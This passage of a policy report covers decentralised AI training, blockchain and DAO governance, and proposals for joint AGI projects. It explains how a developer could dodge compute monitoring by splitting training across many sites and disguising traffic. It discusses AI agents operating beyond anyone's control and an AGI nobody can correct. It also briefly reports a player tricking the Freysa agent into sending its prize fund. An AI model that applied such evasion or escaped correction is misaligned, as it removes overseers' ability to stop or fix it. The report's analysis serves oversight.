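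A site with 16 H100s would do about 5.5 × 10²² operations in 100 days, assuming each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second. A training run of 10²⁵ operations would therefore need about 180 sites and 2,900 chips. If efficiency falls as Epoch AI's estimate implies, matching an ordinary run of that size would take about 640 sites and 10,000 chips. Each site would also have to hold the whole model, which limits the model to very roughly 80 billion parameters unless the operator splits it into stages, as Pluralis did.

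A determined government could probably manage 640 small sites. A company would find it harder, because it would have to buy or rent 10,000 advanced chips, pay for the electricity and keep a lot of people quiet. A low limit therefore makes evasion slower, more expensive and more likely to leave evidence, though still possible.

The sites also have to communicate. Kryś and colleagues suggest that cloud companies could look for suspicious patterns in how much data a cluster sends and which internet addresses it contacts. But a company that hosts only one piece of the run may see nothing unusual, so the companies would have to share information. A developer could also disguise the pattern by lengthening the interval between updates, which was already about 38 minutes for INTELLECT-1.

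Kryś and colleagues think these methods make structuring much more feasible, but they are unsure how likely anyone is to try it. They say work on customer checks and monitoring is too slow to deal with the risk. Checks built into the chips might eventually help, since they wouldn't rely on a cloud company noticing anything.

Export controls remain useful, because low-communication training changes where the chips can be but a developer still needs at least as many of them. It does weaken any control that relies on restricting the fast links between clusters. Kryś and colleagues suggest that governments pay more attention to the connections inside each server and to the speed of the chips' memory, which still limit training when the sites are far apart.

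### A crowd of contributors

Hidden runs are less of a concern in decentralised training, because it is hard to recruit strangers in secret. Pluralis showed its run's progress and the machines' locations on a public website. Kryś and colleagues worry more about a publicly known run that nobody can stop.

Regulators could restrict the use of even an open-weight model by closing the large clusters needed to run it for many users. A true peer-to-peer network could replace those clusters. If it both trained and ran a model, a regulator would have no obvious person to hold responsible and no particular building to close. People who work on decentralised AI recognise this problem, but Kryś and colleagues found no clear solution to it.

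Neither of the two open runs in the table was like that. Pluralis decided which machines could join and gave each one a credential that soon expired, so it could remove contributors by refusing to renew theirs. It also ran the first and last stages on its own machines. Those machines supplied about 30% of the computing power, and the model couldn't train without them. Pluralis could have ended the run in minutes. Avraham and colleagues acknowledge that the run "was not decentralized".

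Covenant-72B had fewer controls of this kind, but it still depended on the validator. Its contributors also exchanged updates through storage provided by Cloudflare, a large American company. A regulator could at least have interrupted the run with an order to Cloudflare, but identifying the contributors would have been much harder because Covenant AI didn't know exactly how many there were. The company has since left Bittensor after a dispute over who really controlled the network, which Covenant AI's founder called "decentralization theatre" (The Block, *'It is decentralization theatre'*).

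The coordinators are there to keep out saboteurs, and Pluralis also had to send new machines to whichever stage was short of them. If contributors could choose their own stage, too many might join one while a shortage at another slowed the whole run. But these jobs may not always need a company. Avraham and colleagues want to create a system that works without central coordination, so the off-switch could disappear as the engineering improves. A government that wants to keep the off-switch would do better to set rules for coordinators now, while they still exist.

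The other concern is that more people will be able to build dangerous models. Training over the internet currently adds little to this risk, because anyone can download a model far better than Covenant-72B. By mid-2025, start-ups in this field had raised about $145 million and aimed to train a model as good as OpenAI's o3 by the end of that year. None of the four models in the table comes close to o3. Kryś and colleagues expect decentralised training to matter more if the companies that now publish their models' weights stop doing so.

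Training over the internet could also matter sooner if contributors improve an existing model instead of training one from scratch. Reinforcement learning is well suited to the internet, and a group that started with a model like Kimi K3.1 Pro would benefit from all the computation Moonshot had already paid for. The group would still need powerful hardware to hold a model that large, but a few dozen well-equipped contributors might be enough to give a strong open model new abilities. They would probably fall below a threshold based on the computation they added.

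### Benefits, and models that nobody holds

Supporters of decentralised training hope it will stop a handful of companies from controlling AI. If thousands of people can train a good model together, they don't have to accept whatever those companies offer. There is demand for this, at least on a small scale. People using 612 different internet addresses tried to join the Pluralis run, and two thirds never got in, mostly because it was full.

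The same facts that limit the danger also limit this benefit. A network far behind the frontier does little to reduce the power of the leading companies. Large companies can also copy any method that works and use it on many more chips.

Private data may be a better reason to train this way. Kryś and colleagues mention conversations, security camera recordings and car data, which their owners would hesitate to give to an AI company. With decentralised training, the owners could keep the data on their own computers and send only model updates. Countries could also work on a model together without sending their citizens' data abroad. But the updates can reveal something about the data, so this protects privacy only if the system also guards against that.

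Large runs are hard to fund because a model that every contributor can copy is difficult to sell. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Koneputugodage and colleagues, 2026), also from Pluralis, proposes that no contributor should ever have the whole model. Each would hold one stage, the network would charge for using the finished model, and the contributors would share the income.

Simply dividing up the model isn't enough. A contributor could leave and rejoin under new names until it had collected every stage. Long and colleagues therefore have neighbouring stages regularly scramble their weights in matching ways. One stage multiplies its output by a random matrix T, and the next multiplies its input by the inverse of T, so the two cancel out:

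output × T × T⁻¹ = output.

The scrambling doesn't change how the model behaves, but neighbouring stages copied at different times no longer fit together. In tests on models of about 0.5 billion and 1 billion parameters, 10,000 rounds of scrambling made almost no difference to the models' quality. When the researchers tried to repair a model assembled from mismatched stages by training it further, they needed at least 60% as much text as they would to train a new model.

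In *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain*, Toth and Oprisa (2026) also give each computer only part of the model, but each computer trains its part separately, with its own learning target. The method nearly matched ordinary training in a small experiment on Wikipedia text. In simulations of slow connections, quality fell sharply once fewer than about 60% of updates arrived on time.

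Avraham and colleagues write that no single party ever has the full weights in their system, but Pluralis could presumably have assembled them whenever it wanted during the Pluralis-8B run. The company had machines in all seven stages and regularly stored copies of each stage.

If the design worked as intended, nobody could download the model, remove its safeguards and run it in private. This would restore a control that developers lose when they release a model's weights. The network could refuse dangerous requests or turn away users who made them. But outsiders would find it hard to examine the model's internal workings, and no single contributor could withdraw the model or repair a fault. Whoever set the network's rules would make those decisions.

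## AI networks run by blockchain code

Many networks that train or sell AI without a central company rely on a blockchain, a public record copied across many computers. In theory, token holders set the network's rules, and programs on the blockchain handle its money. Supporters hope this will stop anyone from seizing control of powerful AI. It could also leave regulators with nobody to question or fine, although in the main court cases so far, authorities have usually found someone.

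### How a DAO makes a decision

A smart contract is a program that runs on a blockchain. Every computer that maintains the blockchain runs the program and has to get the same result, so no single operator can change the outcome. The program can also hold money and pay it out under conditions that its authors wrote into the code. A DAO uses smart contracts as both its bank account and its voting system. A typical decision has five steps:

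1. Someone with enough tokens submits a proposal, which includes the code to carry it out.
2. Token holders vote, usually with one vote per token. They can also delegate their votes to a representative.
3. The program checks whether the proposal has a majority and whether turnout reached the quorum, or minimum.
4. A successful proposal usually waits for a day or more, which gives opponents time to react.
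5. The program carries out the proposal, for example by sending money. No manager or bank has to agree.

Suppose a DAO has a million tokens and a quorum of 40,000 votes. If token holders cast 30,000 votes for paying a developer and 15,000 against, the payment goes through, although holders of only 3% of the tokens supported it.

Voting is only part of how a DAO works. *Systematizing DAO Governance* (Madhwal, Lebedev and colleagues, 2026) also covers who can make proposals, how many votes a proposal needs, what can delay it, who can step in during an emergency, and which outside services the DAO depends on. A few people can hold the emergency powers even in a DAO where everyone can vote.

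### Paying for AI with tokens

A smart contract can pay someone to run an AI model, but it can't check whether the model is any good. Bittensor has its participants judge each other's work instead. *Bittensor Protocol* (Lui and Sun, 2025) describes it as the largest decentralised AI project by market value. The network consists of "subnets", each a marketplace for one kind of work, such as answering prompts or storing data. A subnet's creator defines the task, "miners" supply the models, computing power or storage, and "validators" test and score what the miners supply. Anyone who owns TAO, the network's currency, can stake (deposit) tokens with a validator. This gives the validator's scores more weight and earns the owner a share of the validator's income.

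The network creates 0.5 TAO every 12 seconds, or about 3,600 a day, worth roughly $1 million at the April 2026 price of $294. Bittensor's *Emissions* explains that this TAO goes into a market for each subnet's own token, and the subnet pays people in that token. By default, 18% of these payments goes to the subnet's owner, 41% to miners, and 41% to validators and the people who staked with them.

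A validator might try to give a friend a high score. To prevent this, the network finds the highest score that validators with at least half of the stake support, and reduces anything above it. Bittensor gives this example:

| | Share of stake | Miner 1 | Miner 2 | Miner 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validator A | 40% | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Validator B | 35% | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Validator C | 25% | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
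| Highest score allowed | | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Share of miners' pay | | 26% | 41% | 33% |

Validator A gave Miner 1 a score of 0.60 but has only 40% of the stake. A and B together have 75%, and both gave at least 0.20, so the network cuts A's score to 0.20. Without any cuts, Miner 1 would have received 33.5% of the pay instead of 26%. If A had 51% of the stake, the network would not cut its score.

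The safeguard therefore fails if one group controls half the stake, which may not be difficult. Lui and Sun studied 64 subnets up to February 2025 and found that in more than half of them, fewer than 1% of wallets held 51% of the stake. That figure overstates the inequality, because most wallets belonged to miners, who can take part without a large stake. But even among validators, the top 1% of wallets typically held about two thirds of the stake. Miners' pay also correlated much more closely with their stake than with their quality scores.

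Lui and Sun work for FLock.io, another decentralised AI company, so they have a reason to look for faults in Bittensor. Their data also ends the day before Bittensor changed how it values subnets, and the concentration may be different now.

SingularityNET, which the AI researcher Ben Goertzel runs, works more like an online shop. Developers list AI services, and customers put tokens into a smart contract that pays the developer for each use. Much of its governance is conventional. It has a foundation and a supervisory council, as well as programmes for community members.

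In 2024 SingularityNET formed an alliance with two similar projects, Fetch.ai and Ocean Protocol. From that July, holders could exchange each SingularityNET token for about 0.43 of a Fetch.ai token, according to Datawallet's *Artificial Superintelligence Alliance (ASI)*. But The Block's *Ocean Protocol withdraws from AI token alliance with Fetch.ai and SingularityNET* notes that each project's foundation kept its own governance. The projects shared a currency without becoming a single decentralised organisation, so a regulator could still write to each foundation.

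### The theft from The DAO

A blockchain network can be hard to control because it may have no company to sue, its members may live in dozens of countries and use pseudonyms, and its code may be impossible to change.

An early project called The DAO tested the last of these. In 2016 it raised about $150 million in ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain, to invest as its members chose. Its program sent out money before updating the member's balance. On 17 June an attacker exploited this by repeating a withdrawal request before the update, and took about 3.6 million ether, then worth around $50 million.

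The code delayed withdrawals of the stolen money by several weeks, which gave Ethereum's users time to argue about what to do. On 20 July most of them switched to a new version of the blockchain that moved the ether to a contract where investors could claim refunds. A minority objected that the program had only done what its code allowed. They kept using the old version, now called Ethereum Classic, where the theft was never reversed.

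So people can reverse even a blockchain's history if enough of them agree. But no regulator ordered the reversal, and Ethereum's users had an unusually strong reason to act because The DAO held a large share of all ether. Most victims of theft could not persuade a blockchain's users to do the same for them.

### Suing an organisation with no address

In September 2022 the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) sued Ooki DAO for running an illegal trading platform. A company called bZeroX originally operated the platform before its founders transferred control to the DAO.

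The CFTC couldn't find anyone to accept the legal papers, so it posted them in the help chat box on the DAO's website and in an online forum, as Kramer Levin's *Ooki DAO default judgment* describes. The court accepted this and classed the DAO as an unincorporated association, a group of people who act together without forming a company, as many clubs do.

Nobody appeared in court to defend the Ooki DAO. A lawyer quoted in Blockworks' *Ooki DAO loses to CFTC after refusal to contest case* suggested this was because anyone who appeared would have identified themselves as a member and might have become personally liable. On 8 June 2023 the judge ruled that the DAO was a "person" under commodities law and ordered it to pay $643,542. Baker McKenzie's *Court holds DAO may be sued as person* (2023) lists three violations, including failing to check customers' identities.

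The judge also ordered any company that hosted the website or registered its address to take the site down. The CFTC had separately found the founders liable for debts arising from the DAO's violations, partly because they were members, according to its enforcement director (CFTC 2023).

The ruling carries less weight as a precedent because the judge heard only one side. It also couldn't remove the smart contracts from the blockchain, and a skilled user could have kept trading without the website. But most customers need a website and most founders can be identified, so regulators still have ways to enforce the law.

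Calling a DAO an association may also change how its members behave. Proskauer's *From Code to Consequence* notes that lawyers have debated whether a DAO could be a general partnership, in which partners are normally liable for the business's debts. An investor with a large stake would have good reason to want the DAO to register as a company, which would make it much easier to regulate.

### Code that nobody can change

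Tornado Cash is a service that hides where cryptocurrency came from. Users deposit a fixed amount, such as 100 ether, into a shared pool and receive a password. They can later use the password to withdraw the same amount to a different account. The more users the pool has, the harder it is to match a withdrawal to its deposit.

In 2020 the developers permanently gave up their ability to alter the pools. They then set up a DAO, whose members could vote on new projects and optional features but not on the pools.

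The US Treasury put Tornado Cash on its sanctions list in August 2022 because North Korean hackers and other criminals had used it to launder money. Six users sued, and on 26 November 2024 a federal appeals court ruled in their favour. Sanctions law allowed the Treasury to block foreign "property", but the court held that Tornado Cash's pools were not property because nobody could own or control them (Willett, 2024, *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*). The pools had kept working despite the sanctions, and North Korea's hackers could still withdraw their money.

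The Treasury lifted its sanctions on Tornado Cash on 21 March 2025, according to Steptoe's *Treasury Department delists Tornado Cash following the Fifth Circuit's decision*. It kept Roman Semenov, one of the developers, on the sanctions list, according to *Treasury Department Officially Delists Sanctions on Tornado Cash* by the DeFi Education Fund, an advocacy group.

The ruling doesn't clearly cover contracts that someone can still change, as Levin, McDonald and colleagues point out in *Fifth Circuit Holds that OFAC May Not Maintain Sanctions*. BCLP's *Fifth Circuit rules OFAC cannot sanction Tornado Cash* suggests that the court's reasoning would not apply to the many DAOs that keep some control over their services.

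It didn't protect the developers from prosecution either. In May 2024 a Dutch court convicted Alexey Pertsev of money laundering and sentenced him to five years and four months in prison, and he appealed. In August 2025 a New York jury convicted Roman Storm of conspiring to run a money transmitting business, and he faces up to five years in prison. The business moved more than $1 billion in criminal proceeds, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Tornado Cash Founder Roman Storm Knowingly Operated a Money Transmitting Business*.

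The jury couldn't agree on the charges of money laundering and evading sanctions. The Block's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm's retrial pushed back to April 2027* (2026) reports that the judge postponed Storm's retrial on these charges to 26 April 2027 and had not yet ruled on his request for an acquittal.

These cases show that a government can imprison the people who built a service and still be unable to shut it down. The threat of prison may discourage future developers, but it doesn't stop code that is already running.

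The gap is smaller for AI, because a smart contract can't realistically run a large model. Every computer on the blockchain would have to repeat the model's calculations, which would be extremely slow and expensive. AI networks therefore run their models on ordinary servers and use the blockchain for payments and records. Even if nobody could alter the payment system, a government could still find the servers and order their owners to shut them down.

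### Who can stop Bittensor

A single organisation can halt transactions on a supposedly decentralised network, as happened with Bittensor in 2024. In May, someone uploaded a fake version of Bittensor's software to PyPI, a public code library, and the software stole the keys to users' wallets. The thief began emptying the wallets at 7:06 p.m. on 2 July and took about 32,000 TAO, worth around $8 million. The Block's *Bittensor identifies vulnerability behind $8 million exploit in post-mortem* (2024) reports that the Opentensor Foundation, the organisation behind Bittensor, noticed the unusual transfers at 7:26. By 7:41 it had put the validators behind a firewall and halted every transaction on the network.

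The foundation probably saved its users a lot of money by acting quickly. But if it can halt the network to stop a thief, a court could order it to halt it for another reason. The foundation also worked with cryptocurrency exchanges to trace the thief. Governments can use these exchanges as control points, because miners have to pay for chips and electricity, and most will need an exchange to turn their tokens into ordinary money.

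Two years later the foundation was still in charge. Bittensor's *Governance* states that there is no on-chain voting and that the foundation holds the three keys that control changes to the software. Bittensor as a whole is therefore not a DAO by the usual definition.

It plans to share some of this power. At least two of the three keyholders would have to approve each change, which would then take effect automatically unless a group of up to 32 major validators and subnet owners blocked it within a day or two. Ordinary token holders would still not get a direct vote. Learn Bittensor's *Governance Plan*, updated in August 2026, says the system is not yet in use.

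These rules were in place when Covenant AI left Bittensor in April 2026. Covenant's founder, Sam Dare, said that Bittensor's co-founder, Jacob Steeves, effectively controlled the three keyholders. He accused Steeves of cutting off payments to Covenant's subnets and selling tokens to pressure the company. The Block reports that TAO fell 15% within two hours, and that Steeves didn't address the accusations directly.

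Steeves has told the community that he stepped down as the foundation's chief executive, according to TAO Daily's *Recap of Bittensor's Novelty Search*. Dare said that Steeves had never really given up control. Dare's account is one side of a business dispute, and he may be wrong about Steeves. But Bittensor's own documents confirm Dare's broader point that a very small group can change the network without a vote.

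### Whose votes count

DAOs that hold votes are often less democratic than they look. Madhwal and colleagues examined 52 of them and found that the largest delegate typically held 42% of the delegated voting power and the top ten held 98%. In about two thirds of the 38 DAOs where they could make the comparison, the largest delegate could reach the quorum alone.

A proposal that reaches quorum can still be voted down. But a delegate with 42% of the votes loses a simple majority vote only if more than 72% of the other votes (42 of the remaining 58 percentage points) go against the delegate, and turnout is rarely that high.

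*Fairness in Token Delegation* (2025) measured the same inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has equal power and 1 if one person has it all. It found values above 0.94 in five major DAOs, and 0.99 in three of them.

Some of this concentration of voting power comes from unequal wealth, since early investors often receive many tokens. Pahari (2026), in *On the Centralization of Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations*, argues that the voting rules concentrate power further. Many DAOs require members to register or stake their tokens before voting, and people with only a few tokens may not bother. Most owners of Tornado Cash's tokens never registered to vote. Delegation saves small holders the effort, but tends to give their votes to a few well-known representatives.

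Exchanges could have even more influence because they hold large numbers of tokens for their customers and could technically use those tokens to vote. According to the research reviewed in *Slaying the Dragon* (2025), they had not done so.

This concentration makes a DAO easier to regulate, because a government may need to deal with only a few people. It also makes a DAO worse at what its supporters want it to do. A rich company or state could buy a large share of the votes. All of Bittensor's tokens were worth about $2.1 billion when Lui and Sun wrote, which is not much for a government that thinks AGI will decide the balance of power. Buying on that scale would push up the price, though.

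### AI agents with their own money

Banks check who their customers are, but a blockchain account requires only a key. An AI agent with the key can spend the money in the account, and since 2024 the exchange Coinbase has offered developers tools for building agents with their own wallets.

The best-known early examples were closer to games or publicity stunts than to businesses. In 2024 the investor Marc Andreessen sent $50,000 in bitcoin to Truth Terminal, a chatbot with a large following on social media. Strangers then sent it a joke cryptocurrency that it had promoted, and its holdings passed $1 million on paper. The chatbot's creator, Andy Ayrey, still managed the wallet.

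Later that year another agent, Freysa, controlled a prize fund and had instructions never to give it away. Players paid for each attempt to persuade it to release the money. After hundreds of failures, one player tricked it into sending about $47,000.

An AI that earns money, rents its own computers and operates outside anyone's control is still speculative. A developer could cut off an agent that used its closed model, while an agent that used a downloaded model would have to pay for hardware. Kimi K3.1 Pro needs about 20 H200 chips, and if each cost $3 an hour to rent, the agent would have to earn more than $500,000 a year to keep running. A smaller model would be much cheaper to run but probably less able to earn the money.

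Such an agent could become a problem for regulators as capable models get cheaper. The Ooki ruling depended on treating a DAO as a group of people, but an agent might have no members to sue. If it kept its money in a contract like Tornado Cash's pools, nobody could freeze it. The authorities would then have to find the companies renting it computers, some of which might not know their customer was an AI.

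Blockchain networks might also hand some of their management to agents. After Covenant left, Steeves proposed letting investors transfer their support from a subnet's owner to "another team, or agent, to manage the system". He didn't say whether he meant an AI agent. If he did, it would be a much bigger change than giving a chatbot money to spend, because the agent would set tasks for people and pay them.

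### The case for spreading power

Rulers have always needed other people's cooperation. A president who wants to ignore an election result needs soldiers and officials willing to help, and a company that breaks the law needs employees who keep quiet. These people can refuse, which is one of the most important limits on power.

If only one company or government had AGI, its leaders could use it to do other people's jobs, and might no longer need soldiers, taxpayers or staff who agreed with them. Courts and voters could still object, but might be unable to enforce their decisions. The leaders could also use AGI to stop anyone else from building it, so their power might last indefinitely.

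Regulation doesn't completely solve this problem, and could make it worse. A control point that lets a responsible government stop a dangerous project also lets a tyrant stop a rival one. People who favour a few closely supervised AI companies are therefore assuming that the supervisors will remain trustworthy, possibly for decades. Supporters of decentralisation would rather have many imperfect AIs under different owners, who could keep one another in check.

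Goertzel wants AGI to develop on an open network, with contributions from many people and no single owner. He has long complained that most AI serves the companies and armies that pay for it, which use it for selling, spying, killing and gambling. He also thinks an AI that starts out helping people with health, education and science is more likely to care about them.

The main objection is that nobody may be able to correct an AGI that nobody owns. If it turned out to have harmful goals, its contributors would have to notice, agree and act together before it could stop them. Ethereum's users acted together in response to a theft in 2016, but they had several weeks and didn't face an opponent more intelligent than they were. Goertzel's proposal is most attractive to people who fear AGI's owners more than AGI itself. It also needs a network that actually spreads power, which neither Bittensor's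 three keys nor the votes in most DAOs would achieve.

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded Ethereum, is more worried about dangerous AI. In 2023 he proposed "d/acc", where "d" stands for defensive, decentralised or democratic, and "acc" for acceleration. He argued that people should speed up technologies that make it easier to defend than to attack, such as vaccines, cleaner indoor air and more secure software. If ordinary people and small countries could protect themselves, the world would have less need of a powerful authority to protect them.

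Defences may arrive too late. Many technologies also help both sides. For example, a tool that finds flaws in software is useful to the people fixing them and the people exploiting them. Defenders have to install every important fix, because missing even one can let an attacker in. Better defences are still worth having, but they don't remove the need to control the most dangerous AI.

Buterin seems to accept part of this objection. In January 2025 he suggested that, if the danger became serious enough, governments should be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two. Large AI chips would stop working unless several international bodies renewed their permission every week. The permission would apply to every chip or none, so a government couldn't shut down only its rivals' chips.

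## Proposals to build AGI jointly

A joint project would replace rival AI projects with one institution in which several states or companies build advanced AI together. The United States proposed something similar for atomic energy in 1946. A joint project would go further than Buterin's off-switch, which would leave the rivals in place and let international bodies stop them all at once.

### The Baruch Plan

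At the time, only the United States had atomic bombs, but its leaders knew that other countries could learn to make them. A group of government advisers, including the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, doubted that inspectors alone could prevent an arms race, because a country could secretly divert uranium from a power station to a bomb factory. They proposed that an international authority should own the world's uranium and run all the dangerous plants. If inspectors then found such a plant under national control, they wouldn't have to work out what it was for, because the rules would forbid it.

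Bernard Baruch, a financier, presented a modified version to the United Nations on 14 June 1946. He added penalties for countries that broke the rules, and the permanent members of the Security Council could not veto these penalties. The United States would give up its bombs only once the system of control was working.

Five days later the Soviet Union proposed the opposite order, in which countries would first ban and destroy atomic weapons and then agree on controls. It also wanted to keep its veto. In December the UN's atomic energy commission approved Baruch's plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. But the plan could not work without the Soviet Union, which tested its own bomb in August 1949.

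Baruch asked the Soviet Union to abandon its secret bomb project and admit foreign inspectors while the United States still had its bombs. Even after giving them up, the Americans would have known how to make more. Soviet leaders also expected the United States and its friends to outvote them in the new authority. The Americans had no reason to disarm in return for a promise nobody could check. Perhaps no plan would have succeeded, because Stalin badly wanted a bomb.

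A joint AGI project could easily run into the same dispute over who goes first. If China had to stop its own work before the United States shared anything, the offer would look much like Baruch's. But it may help that neither country has superintelligence yet, because they could agree on terms before either knows who would have won.

### Four designs

The main proposals for AGI answer the same few questions in different ways.

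| | CERN for AI | MAGIC | Intelsat for AGI | Open Global Investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who joins? | A group of governments | Any country that signs the treaty | A few democracies at first | Anyone who buys shares |
| Who owns the result? | The members, who may publish much of it | Member countries share the benefits | Members, according to investment | Shareholders |
| Who decides? | A council of governments | One institution acting for its members | Members, with votes weighted by investment | Company boards, under government rules |
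| What happens to outside projects? | They continue | They become illegal above a certain size | Members ban them from frontier training | They continue under the same rules |

CERN is the particle physics laboratory near Geneva that twelve European countries founded in the 1950s. Its members share the cost of machines that few of them could afford alone, each has one vote on its council, and its scientists publish their results. A CERN for AI would do the same with large clusters of chips. This arrangement suits basic research, but publishing everything would be reckless if the project learned how to build a dangerous AI. CERN also never stopped anyone else from building an accelerator, so a similar laboratory for AI would do little to slow OpenAI or Anthropic.

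Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, revive much of the thinking behind the Baruch Plan. Their consortium would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Members would ban training runs outside the consortium above a set limit (the paper suggests 10²⁴ operations), which cloud companies would enforce. Members would also restrict sales of AI chips and chipmaking equipment to countries that did not join. *Taking control* (2023) recommends the same combination, on the grounds that a worldwide cap would let the consortium study dangerous AI without having to race anyone.

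MAGIC would start with AI about as capable as GPT-4 and try to rebuild it in a form that researchers could prove safe. It would move on to more capable AI only if this worked. Its scientists would work on computers cut off from the internet, undergo strict background checks and promise not to join a similar project afterwards. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest a neutral site, such as Singapore. All members would share the benefits, probably starting with scientific discoveries such as new medicines.

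This plan was easier to imagine in 2023, before anyone could download models much stronger than GPT-4. The consortium would now begin by making safe versions of something weaker than the public already has, and a ban on training would not remove the existing models. The proposed limit on training compute looks loose for decentralised projects, since Covenant-72B, which a loose group of contributors trained over the internet, used only about half of it. It looks very strict for the many companies that have already gone far beyond it. Hausenloy and colleagues expect the limit to fall as training methods improve, but they don't discuss how to persuade governments to agree to it.

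Intelsat, which built the first global system of communications satellites, is a less familiar precedent. *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes how it worked. The United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia set up Intelsat in 1964. Members invested money, paid to use the satellites, and had free access to the technology. COMSAT, a private American company, managed the system and hired other firms to build it. By 1969 the satellites covered every continent, in time to broadcast the moon landing.

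Each country's share of the votes depended on how much it used the system. The United States started with 60.1% and was guaranteed at least 50.5%. But the most important decisions needed another 12.5% on top of the American votes, so at least some Europeans had to agree. For certain decisions, such as budgets and launches, the extra share needed fell to 8.5% after 60 days of deadlock. Canada, Japan and Australia together had exactly 8.5%, so the Europeans could delay these decisions but not block them permanently.

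The Americans got these favourable terms quickly by promising to renegotiate them later. The permanent agreements, which took effect in 1973, capped their share at 40%, and COMSAT began to hand over management.

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* adapts this design. A small group of democracies would found the project and ban frontier training outside it, and the United States would hold 52% of the votes. The author thinks most of the benefit would come from the project's monopoly on AGI and from making it harder for the leading country to slide into dictatorship.

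Forethought acknowledges that AGI would be more important militarily than communications satellites. It also points out that the United States depends more on its allies for AI than it did for satellites, which gives the Americans a reason to share.

But the United States used Intelsat to compete in the Cold War, hoping to bring satellites to developing countries before the Soviet Union did. In 1971 the Soviet Union set up a rival system, Intersputnik, which remained small. Unlike a small rival in satellite communications, which does little harm, a small AGI project with poor safety could be a disaster for everyone, including the members of the larger project.

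*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposes that one or more companies build AGI and that people worldwide be able to buy shares in them. Governments would set safety rules, require better corporate governance and reduce the risk of the companies being seized. They could also add international agreements where possible. Protection against seizure is essential, because a foreign government would gain little from owning shares that the US government could cancel as soon as AGI arrived.

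Bostrom describes the model as "basically the status quo", though the two only partly match. Gulf government funds already own stakes in several leading AI companies, but Chinese investors would struggle to buy one. Bostrom isn't strongly convinced that the model is the best option, and mainly wants people to compare it with the others. According to *Open Global Investment comparisons and critique*, he considers it robust because it relies on property rights instead of a new institution, and people have tested property rights for centuries.

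This ownership model has the real advantage of needing no treaty before it can start, but a share gives its owner some of the profits and little say over how a government uses the AI. If OpenAI won the race, a Chinese pension fund with 2% of the company would be richer, but that would not make the Chinese army any safer. If several companies took part, they would also keep racing one another unless the safety rules stopped them.

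### What governments support

No government had adopted MAGIC, an Intelsat for AGI or Bostrom's model by early December 2026. The closest thing to a CERN for AI is the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), which seven countries and the European Commission launched in Paris on 2 December. The French presidency's announcement, *L'Europe lance EFAI* (Élysée, 2026), lists the countries as Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland. They will combine public computing capacity with private investment to create a research laboratory.

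The laboratory will be a nonprofit, and private partners have promised €800 million over five years, according to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle* (2026). Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports initial funding of more than €1 billion and says work is expected to begin in the second quarter of 2027.

Le Fil IA's *Sept pays européens lancent à Paris l'initiative EFAI* (2026), a summary written by AI agents, reports that the laboratory would have 100 million hours of chip time a year. If that is right, it could run about 11,400 chips continuously. xAI had around 200,000 in a single cluster in 2025, so EFAI would be large for a university project but small for a frontier developer. Its aim is looser than building AGI: it will study new kinds of AI, such as models of the physical world.

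Telecompaper describes EFAI as part of an effort to rely less on American and Chinese suppliers. Its sponsors do not present it as a way to end the race. At the end of the Paris conference, French President Emmanuel Macron said Europeans had no choice but to accelerate and that "we can win this race" (Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race*, 2026). If EFAI succeeds, it will probably add a competitor.

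Supervising AI has wider support than building it jointly. In September 2026, the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for compulsory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). Such a body could inspect separate projects without replacing them.

### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

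AGI projects can also merge without a treaty. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI worried that the last stage of AGI development would become a race with too little time for safety. It promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any safety-conscious project that shared its values and came close to building AGI before OpenAI did. OpenAI would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

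In the Armstrong model, this kind of merger would be unusually useful. Suppose three teams have capabilities of 1.5, 1.4 and 0.9, all of them know these figures, and enmity is 1. The leader is only 0.1 ahead, so it chooses a safety level of 0.1 and runs a 90% risk of disaster. If the second team drops out, the leader is 0.6 ahead of its nearest rival and the risk falls to 40%, even before the second team does anything to help.

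It is doubtful whether the promise still stands. In April, Altman published a new list of principles for OpenAI, *Our principles* (2026), which doesn't include it. In *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*, Desmarais (2026) took the omission to mean that OpenAI would no longer step aside. But the charter is still on OpenAI's website, and Altman didn't say he was withdrawing it. He wrote that OpenAI expected to need periods of collaboration with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. That suggests joint work on a particular problem, after which the companies could go back to competing.

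OpenAI's promise to step aside was always easy to avoid, because OpenAI would decide for itself whether a rival was safety-conscious and the promise applies only if the rival is ahead. Some forecasters expect AI to outperform the best human research teams in 2027, so Anthropic might already meet the two-year test. But OpenAI is roughly level with Anthropic and could reasonably say it is just as close. Stepping aside would also be much harder for OpenAI now, with thousands of staff and billions of dollars from investors, than it would have been in 2018, when it was a small nonprofit.

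### Sharing the prize

A windfall clause would let companies remain separate but give them less to gain from winning the race. Each company promises to donate much of its profit to good causes if AI ever makes it extraordinarily rich. Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed the idea in 2020, mainly to share the benefits of AI more fairly. In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), Bova, Müller and Harack added the clause to the Armstrong model and found that it could also make the race safer.

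Let τ be the share of the prize that the winner gives away, and let d measure how much the teams dislike the causes that receive it. If d is 0, a team values the donation as much as winning the money itself. If d is 1, it thinks the donation is as bad as a disaster. The clause changes the enmity between teams from e to

e(1 − τ)/(1 − τd).

The donated part of the prize is worth the same to a team whether it wins or loses, so the teams compete only for the rest. The new enmity is lower than e whenever d is less than 1. So when teams know one another's capabilities and the leader isn't already completely safe, any pledge makes the race safer, as long as the teams prefer the donations at least slightly to a disaster.

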